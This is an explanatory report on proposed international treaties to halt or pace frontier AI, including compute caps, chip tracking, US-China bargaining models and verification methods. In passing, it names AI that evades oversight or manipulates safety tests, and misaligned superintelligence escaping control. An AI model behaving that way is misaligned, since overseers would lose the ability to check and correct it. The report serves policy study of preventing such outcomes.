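| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | Over 10 weeks |
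| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Over 2 years |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' theoretical speed, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for the whole cluster. The two kinds of limit support each other, because someone with a small hidden cluster could easily exceed the lower threshold but would need years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

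The ban starts at a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even in August 2025, this threshold was below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low as a buffer against better training methods. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its parties already had, and that navies scrapped dozens of large warships as a result.

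AI models are harder to scrap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of these. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

For a run between the two main thresholds, the developer would have to give a new Coalition Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw something worrying. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 H100s to what a well-funded university lab has. Such a lab, in any member country, would need permission from both the United States and China for a project that used its whole cluster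 for more than a week. The technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They proposed limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Who runs it

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same training limits but a more conventional agency, under a council of 15 states. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the other ten are filled by election, and most decisions need a majority. If the agency doesn't respond to a planned training run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead.

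In the November draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. Each can also veto the technical body's actions. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries matter most and that a small council can respond faster. The two would also use their own intelligence services to check each other's compliance, so neither would have to rely on an international agency.

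The change creates a weakness because the council must approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, by consensus. Read literally, the draft lets either China or the United States block an inspection on its own territory. In the earlier version, a majority could have overruled them. A refusal would be suspicious, and the other country would still have its satellites and informants, but it would lose the most direct way to check the site.

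A council of two would also deadlock whenever its members disagreed. As a partial remedy, the draft would let the head of the technical body change the thresholds in urgent cases, for up to thirty days, without waiting for the council.

### Chips and research

Under Article V, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely.

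Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. Article VII would let chips continue running existing models, so the public would keep today's AI services, but operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

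Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips. A country that wanted to build ASI would then have to rebuild the supply chain, which might take a decade or more. They decided the extra safety was not clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use.

Limits on chips don't stop algorithmic progress. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in just under six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

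Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. The technical body would classify this research as either "controlled" or "banned". It would monitor controlled research, and parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Restricted and legal research would often be hard to tell apart, because a technique that trains a better medical model on less data might also work for a general-purpose one.

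Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens came up with it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

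### States that stay out

A treaty can't impose duties on states that haven't joined it, so the draft relies on what its members refuse to sell and what they agree to tolerate. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Sales of other advanced chips to non-members would need authorisation and tracking. The definition of "advanced" covers anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a strict reading would give the technical body a say over much of the electronics trade with non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored AI chips in member countries, although the commentary notes that members could withdraw this access too.

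Members would also promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against ASI projects in non-member states. Article XII lists sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. Other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that left the agreement would have to give up its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period, and would then be treated like any other non-member.

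Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

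### What comes from the nuclear treaty

The preamble and Article I follow the NPT most closely. Like the NPT, the draft begins with the catastrophe it wants to prevent and promises access to the peaceful uses of the technology, and its first article states the central commitment. Other clauses also have NPT models:

- The ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders resembles the NPT's rules on transferring weapons, nuclear material and specialised equipment.
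- The Executive Council imitates the board of governors that oversees the IAEA, whose inspectors check compliance with the NPT.
- Countries could keep using their AI chips under supervision, much as states without nuclear weapons may run reactors if they admit inspectors.
- A review conference would meet every three years, compared with every five for the NPT.

The remaining provisions are based on other treaties. The challenge inspections and dispute procedure come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the rules for declaring and consolidating chips are modelled on START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals.

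The NPT is a weaker model than these parallels suggest. It accepts that five countries have nuclear weapons, whereas the draft allows nobody to have ASI. The NPT has also survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues consider a single unauthorised ASI comparable in danger to a large-scale nuclear war, so their agreement would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

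In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft, Scher says the precedents show only that states have done similar things before, not that stopping superintelligence would be easy. He says restraint is harder with AI than with nuclear technology because AI promises much larger benefits. But unlike nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, a misaligned ASI would kill its owner along with everyone else, which favors restraint only if leaders believe it.

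### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole text at once. They sketch a possible path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking AI hardware at home.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other in confidence about their most consequential AI systems each year, and give notice of major training runs.
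3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, with more countries joining.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence once those solutions are in place.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 resembles the first item of stage two. But the published outcomes of that visit include no promise about cyberattacks and no requirement to give notice of training runs.

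Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt, and that finding every cluster down to 16 chips would probably be challenging. A small group using ordinary computers to work on an entirely different approach to AI might also escape notice. MIRI responded to the political objection by noting that support for a policy can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

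The draft's technical assumptions have become outdated faster than its political ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be sufficient if states implemented it then. They judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much just by running, so the draft concentrates on preventing new training. If models could do a substantial part of AI research, they write, an agreement would also have to control how people use them, and checking this would be harder and perhaps impossible. By September 2026, Amodei was attributing the recent acceleration of AI mainly to AI's help in building its successors. An agreement signed now would probably need the controls on use that the draft leaves out.

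### Where the proposals disagree

The distinction between halting and pacing AI development is not clear-cut. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and algorithmic progress adds the equivalent of another threefold, for a combined factor of roughly 15. A fixed compute cap stops the growth in compute but not the algorithmic progress, so it is a form of pacing even if its supporters call it a moratorium.

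Miotti's treaty would lower the cap on training compute over time to try to halt AI progress rather than only slow it. If research makes training three times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years. A single H100 using 8-bit arithmetic can do 10²¹ operations in about 12 days, so governments would eventually have to police individual chips. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to avoid this. A cap might slow the efficiency gains, since labs need compute for their experiments, but the gains might speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

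Amodei and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want something much looser than either text. IFP, an American think tank, recommends preparing for a possible slowdown. It wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

The proposals also differ in whether they limit inputs or capabilities. Inspectors can count chips and FLOP before a model exists, but a model's danger comes from its capabilities. A cap on data-centre power has the same problem, and it would allow more computing each year as chips became more efficient. Testers can measure capabilities only after a model exists, and then only imperfectly. Most proposals therefore combine the two kinds of limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which to stop.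 Scher and colleagues define ASI by its capabilities but would enforce their ban on it almost entirely by limiting inputs.

The last big disagreement is about timing. Scher and colleagues want limits to apply before anyone trains a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret data centres. Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may act only after seeing concrete harm, so they recommend requiring companies to report incidents even before there is a treaty.

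OpenAI's July 2026 breach suggests how a trigger might work in practice. It was up to the company to decide whether the incident was serious enough to activate its promise to pause. Under a conditional treaty, a national institute would decide instead, and it might have to rule within days, on incomplete evidence, against one of its own country's leading companies.

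## Who would have to join, and why would they?

Most proposals start with the United States and China because, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts it, their companies are "far and away" the leaders in frontier AI. If either stayed out, the other would have little reason to hold back. Together, they could make it very hard for anyone else to build a frontier model.

### The other countries that matter

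The two still couldn't run an agreement alone, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control steps in making chips. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) points out that American export controls already depend on these four agreeing to hurt their companies' business in China. An agreement that included China might let those companies sell there again, under supervision. But a cap on total chip production, which the MIRI draft allows for, would reduce their sales everywhere.

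Countries that host large data centres matter too, since a company can rent chips abroad and train a model there. The rich Gulf states, an important example, have moved closer to Washington under Trump but are also close to Beijing and, according to Axios, have little incentive to choose a side. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using access to American chips as leverage for deals with such swing states. A rule announced in November 2026 gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which chip buyers need extra safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. The government could use that discretion to reward countries that accept inspections, though so far it has aimed the rule at China.

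### Could the companies do it themselves?

Companies train the models and control most of the chips, but they can't sign treaties, so governments would have to bind them. Governments might have to restrain competition between these companies as well as rivalry with China. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that AI companies blame China for the race, though they seem to face the strongest pressure from each other.

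*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is intermediate, racing and slowing down are both stable, and when it is high, only slowing down is stable.

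For example, suppose both firms' profits would grow 20% a year if they raced and 10% if they kept level with safety research. If they started level, both would earn more by choosing the slower pace once the risk of disaster exceeded roughly 10% a year. That threshold is very high because the example assumes the firms care only about their own lost profits. A government that also counted everyone else's losses would want to slow down at a much lower risk.

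Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can keep new capabilities internal for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes might therefore help the companies trust each other, as well as reassure the public.

### Is restraint in each country's interest?

Martin and Kelly argue in Just Security that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on what each side thinks it could win and lose.

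*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more conditional version of the same conclusion, using a model with explicit payoffs. Two countries each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe loss is worth 0. A country that races while an equally capable rival pauses has about an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on expert surveys. Losing control harms both countries equally, and the model expresses that harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

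The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries, A and B, and gives A's average score.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | How sure A must be that B will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | A races regardless |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | A pauses regardless |

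If the harm from a loss of control is below about 1.6, A should race whatever B does, and if it is above about 8.9, A should pause whatever B does. Between those values, A faces a trust dilemma, in which it should pause only if it trusts B enough to pause too. The greater the harm would be, the less trust A needs in order to pause.

Now suppose A becomes convinced that it can race without risk. It then expects to score 0.82 by racing while B pauses, compared with 0.50 for a joint pause, however bad losing control would be. Even if A sees some risk, it gains by racing alone as long as it puts that risk below about 6%, when the harm from losing control is set at 5. B, which still puts the risk at 15%, then does slightly better by racing too. So one overconfident government is enough to start a race that leaves both worse off.

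The two cut-offs also depend on the belief that victory would be decisive. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, they would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage, and they think cooperation could also make it less likely that an opponent gets one.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize. But a shared risk still falls on the country that takes it. The article compares the technology to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. At that risk, the formulas above give a lone racer an average of 0.41, less than the 0.50 from a joint pause, even if the racer considers ruin no worse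 than defeat. The article's argument is stronger if a country expects its rival to race anyway, because it then scores 0.25 by racing and 0.18 by pausing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gets an even worse result from a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

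All these models leave out a lot. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and they assume that a pause makes ASI completely safe. If years of research didn't solve alignment, the 0.50 for a joint pause would be too high. The costs in the table represent what leaders believe and are not measurements.

### The follower's problem

The table assumes that the two countries are level. Suppose instead that the United States is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice, and that both rate the harm from losing control at 3. The United States then does better by pausing, whether China pauses or races. China does better by racing, because racing while the United States pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. China would join a mutual pause only if it rated the harm above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 if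 the two were level.

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race is strongest when the countries are level, but their own formulas imply that a mutual pause is easiest to sustain at exact parity and gets harder as the gap grows. That result fits an earlier argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because it helps both countries get transformative AI at about the same time, which preserves the balance of power.

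Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader eventually stops and waits. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the leading country would have to let its lead shrink, which is the part Washington likes least. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that after the September summit, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" the two countries' AI efforts because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Amodei's plan also assumes that the United States keeps its hardware advantage.

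The two countries could avoid the problem by building the technology together. An article in Lawfare proposes OpenSeek, a joint laboratory that would receive both governments' AI investments. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, so neither country would come second. But it would require the integration that Trump rejected. Patell and Guest make the less ambitious suggestion that the United States demonstrate it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. That might make coming second less frightening, but a later president could reverse that policy.

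### The threat of throttling

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose pressure instead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they start from the premise that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

The example above shows how such a threat could work:

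1. With a pausing United States, China gains about 0.03 by racing, or 3% of what a safe win is worth to it.
2. Washington threatens to restrict trade, in AI hardware or more widely, if China refuses to slow down. If China expects to lose more than that 3%, it does better by agreeing.
3. The United States slows down too. If it kept racing, China would gain about 0.06 by racing, and the threat would have to be twice as large.
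4. Washington holds off as long as China complies. If it restricted trade anyway, China would have nothing to gain by complying.

The threatened penalty would have to be much larger if China is less worried about losing control. If China rates the harm from losing control at 1 instead of 3, the penalty would have to exceed 15% of the value of winning. That could be more than any trade measure can impose if Beijing thinks the winner will dominate the world.

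The strongest objection is that China can retaliate by restricting its own exports. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. American companies would suffer as well. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Beijing might therefore doubt that Washington would carry out the threat, or keep it up for as long as an agreement must last.

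Restrictions on AI hardware avoid some of this, because China can't yet replace the best foreign chips. But the United States already bars China from buying them, so it can't use a new ban as a threat. It could threaten to close loopholes, or offer to relax the controls in exchange for pacing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as divided between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. A threat to tighten controls, or a promise to relax them, has little influence while Beijing can't predict American policy.

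### An agreement without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the U.S. and Chinese governments can agree on which catastrophes to avoid, even though they don't trust each other and probably won't. Neither would benefit from AI that replicates on its own, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering.

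Wagman proposes that the countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, each country would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached that capability. The countries would not negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that countries are better off complying.

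This needs less trust, but a government still needs some confidence that its rival will pause. In the table, a government that puts the cost at 5 has to be only 20% sure, so fairly weak monitoring could be enough. One that puts the cost at 2 has to be 79% sure. Wagman's approach therefore works best between governments that already take the danger seriously.

Warning signs that trigger restrictions may also be no easier to negotiate than a speed limit on AI development. AI is already helping to build its successors. If that counts as a warning sign, the restrictions would apply from the first day. If it doesn't, the two sides have to decide how much more automation to allow, which is itself a negotiation about speed.

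### What China says about joining

Chinese officials have neither accepted nor clearly ruled out a binding limit. Their first response to the American calls for a slowdown was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) interpreted this to mean that Beijing, like Trump, had rejected the idea.

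Guo's answer the next day was more open. Guo said that China wanted to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and had just published a new version of its AI safety framework. Guo did not mention a cap, a pause or inspections.

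China took a similar position at the Security Council in September 2025, when a senior White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. China's preference for the UN fits badly with the MIRI draft, in which only two countries sit on the council. But China also negotiates directly with the United States, as the AI dialogue agreed in September shows, and it could ask the UN to endorse a bilateral deal later.

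Chinese commentators are more suspicious. Qi (2026) interviewed several for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said American companies want everyone else to slow down because Chinese models are catching up. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade dismissed talk of runaway AI as a cover for the companies' own interests. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, blamed American zero-sum thinking but called for coordination among major economies.

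The Global Times picks its experts, so these interviews are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think. They do show how a proposal that combined pacing with tighter export controls would look in Beijing. Soviet history adds to the suspicion. When a Townhall columnist brought up American–Soviet nuclear coordination at a recent meeting in Beijing, the reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

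### States that stay outside

Even if both countries joined, a single careless project elsewhere could undo the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes people who worked on the draft agreement, also lists less dramatic problems. Researchers might move to a country without limits, and member countries might secretly move forbidden work there. Companies there could also undercut competitors that have to pay for safety and monitoring, who would then lobby their own governments not to join.

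The team would mostly try to get outsiders to join. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help them pay for monitoring. The United States and China would pay for much of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive. These offers would appeal most to countries with few chips. A country that already has many would give up more by joining, but the team expects such a country to depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

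Besides the draft's chip embargo and sanctions, outsiders would face bans on exporting their AI services to members, limits on some raw materials and, if that failed, visa bans. The team also wants to keep expertise from leaving member countries, so members would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, and researchers who did banned work abroad would risk arrest.

The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek forbidden weapons. North Korea is an awkward precedent, because crippling sanctions did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. A better reason for optimism is that AI chips are harder to make than nuclear weapons. If China, the United States and their close allies joined the agreement, the team thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art chips, and its existing chips would gradually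 wear out.

Denying chips to countries outside the coalition would delay them, but the length of the delay depends on algorithmic progress. A country with 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to repeat the training run of Grok 4. If the compute needed for the same result kept falling threefold a year, then after four years the same chips could do it in about six months. Restrictions on research inside the coalition would probably slow this progress, and the team expects a country with little compute to need many years to make up the difference.

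## How could limits on chips and training be checked?

To check a limit on AI training, a government has to know how many AI chips the other side has, where they are and what they are computing. People can count chips, photograph the buildings that house them and meter their electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the chips are running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

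Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, break the problem down. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which also proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Their principle is that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, meaning some arrangement that detects and stops violations. An agreement then has three jobs:

- **Prevent uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips must go from the factory into monitored facilities.
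- **Detect hidden capacity:** someone has to find the existing chips that their owners haven't declared.
- **Prevent escape from control:** chips in monitored facilities must not do forbidden work.

A comparison of eight published proposals found that they concentrate on preventing escape. Two contain no measures for finding hidden chips.

The table shows what governments could check as a chip moves from the factory into use.

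| Stage | What a check can prove | What it reveals | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | How many chips came out | Production volumes, and trade secrets if inspectors see the process | Company records do, international inspections don't |
| Sale and delivery | Who holds each chip, and perhaps where | Customers, and possibly the location of military computers | Partly |
| Site visit | That the equipment matches the declaration | Layout, inventory and cabling | The methods do |
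| Power and network monitoring | Whether chips are running, and roughly how they work together | Some details of the grid and the workload | Power meters do, network hardware that both sides trust doesn't |
| Records of computation | Whether a training run stayed within the rules | Ideally only a pass or a fail | Some components do, the full system doesn't |

### From the factory to the buyer

TSMC, which makes the processors for almost all advanced AI chips, also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Because several companies contribute to each finished chip, inspectors could compare the number of processors with the number of memory stacks and packaged chips. A large discrepancy would suggest that some chips had gone missing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also suggests visiting the factories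 to measure their output and check that it meets any agreed hardware rules.

Companies could probably accept showing inspectors how many chips they make, but would be more reluctant to show how they make them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), predicts that companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and their governments, would intensely resist any check that exposes trade secrets.

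Koopmanschap and Barten think that controls on factories and sales like those in the MIRI draft would be enough today, if states tracked each new chip until its installation. If tracking failed, states could halt production altogether, because only a handful of factories would have to close. Nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces these rules at home, and they don't examine how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was doing so.

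Once chips leave the factory, a registry would record who owns each one, which requires a way to tell chips apart. Nvidia's H100 already contains a secret digital key that can be used to identify it, although experts disagree about how secure such keys are. If inspectors update the registry in person, they could use a much simpler method, such as gluing glitter to each chip and photographing the random pattern, which is hard to copy.

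A chip registry that includes locations would make smuggling easier to notice, but armed forces don't want rivals to know where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest that the registry could instead record which government is responsible for each chip. That government would have to account for the chip when asked.

Some of this information is already available. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has identified the buildings that house only about 15%, though it was just looking for large sites. IFP recommends that the American export-control agency track sales of US chips. Governments could start tracking sales before they agree on any limit, which would leave fewer chips to search for later.

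### What inspectors can learn on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that such inspections could begin immediately. MIRI compares them to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and would also have inspectors look for tampering and audit the site's security.

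Inspectors who visit a data centre learn few of the operator's secrets. They see racks and cables, but they can't read a model's weights by looking at a chip. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of much more sensitive places under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips next to secret military equipment, since that would make an otherwise fairly harmless visit unacceptable.

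Inspectors can't keep re-examining millions of chips, so they would check each site thoroughly once, then return when the operator replaced equipment, when the other side demanded a challenge inspection, or at random. Cameras, seals and other sensors would monitor the sites between visits. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, finds a similar pattern in older treaties, where international institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspect each other directly. It recommends relying mainly on continuous monitoring for AI too, with visits as a backup.

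AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and check digital records could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a large company's declared data centres, because many employees would know about such a run. It is less convincing for a secret government project, since, as Harack and colleagues point out, a government can choose loyal staff and keep everyone else away from the inspectors.

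### What power and network traffic show

The simplest thing to verify is that chips are off. A data centre's operator can cut the power to the whole building from a single point, and a meter can show that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort for keeping reliable control of declared sites when monitoring fails.

At declared sites, a total halt is therefore easier to check than pacing. Most of the sophisticated verification technology exists so that permitted work can continue. Even the MIRI draft needs some of it, because the draft lets companies keep running existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring under the draft starts with determining whether chips are running an existing model (inference) or training a new one.

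Electricity use shows roughly how many chips are busy, but even detailed measurements inside a data centre can't yet reliably identify the type of work the chips are doing. Measurements taken a thousand times a second can leak the operator's data, while totals over longer periods don't pose the same danger. Records from a national grid could help expose undeclared data centres, but they also describe infrastructure that a country wants to protect from attack.

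Network connections are more informative. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of chips that serves users needs little bandwidth to the outside. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into pods of dozens to hundreds of chips and check that only slow connections run between them. The pods could still serve users, but training a very large model would become much more expensive. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate by Scher and Thiergart that such hardware arrangements could make forbidden work about a hundred times as costly.

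Using slow connections between chips to limit training would reveal nothing about the operator's data or models, which is a big advantage over other methods. But slow connections would also hamper legitimate work that needs many chips, and changing the training limit could mean rearranging the hardware. They wouldn't be a complete ban either, since someone might still pay the extra cost or find a training method that needs less communication.

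### Evidence of what the chips computed

Inspectors need evidence about the computation itself to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, but companies and governments don't want to hand over their code, data or weights to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose getting around this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the file, but if anyone later changes even one character of the file, the string no longer matches it.

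Suppose China wants to check a training run in the United States. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Experts from both countries inspect the American data centre and install sensors that would show any tampering.
2. During training, the hardware calculates commitments for the code, the data and the results, and sends these strings to China. The files stay with the American operator.
3. The operator later sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both governments have inspected and continue to monitor.
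4. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and run China's tests on them, for example by adding up the FLOP. The American side doesn't see the secret parts of the tests, and the Chinese side doesn't see the files.
5. Both governments learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the files.

Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to see whether they produce the same files. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but a random sample can be enough. If 1% of a data centre's records cover forbidden work, 300 records chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is true whether the data centre keeps a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. However, leading AI hardware may not produce exactly the same numbers when it repeats a calculation, so inspectors would need to distinguish harmless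 differences from false records.

There are two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips such as the H100. The chip keeps data hidden even from others with access to the computer, and issues a signed statement of what code it ran. The other puts recording devices in the network that calculate commitments for all the traffic between pods. This method could also cover older chips that lack confidential computing.

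Both sides would have to trust the equipment. That is a problem for advanced AI chips, which have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Nobody knows how to examine a whole chip for hidden functions without destroying it, and even if one chip is clean, the next might not be. Network devices can be much simpler. American and Chinese engineers could design them together and have them made in an older type of factory with fewer secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues therefore think that equipment around the AI chips is politically more promising than new functions inside them.

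Timing also matters, because a forbidden model may already exist if the check comes after training. Governments could instead lock the chips until both sides had approved the training plan, but a rival that controlled the lock could also switch off a country's computers. An operator might prefer to delay revealing its records until they are less sensitive, while the other side would want them as soon as possible.

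Military computers are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues suggest putting some in sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to a secret location. The containers would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened them. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because sending this evidence might reveal the location.

If automated tests gave an unclear result, human assessors could examine the files inside the neutral data centre and report only a yes or a no. But their memories couldn't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so they might reveal what they had seen. To prevent this, the report mentions banning them from working for AI companies or governments for some years and, at the extreme, having them live in isolation for years.

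### How soon it could work

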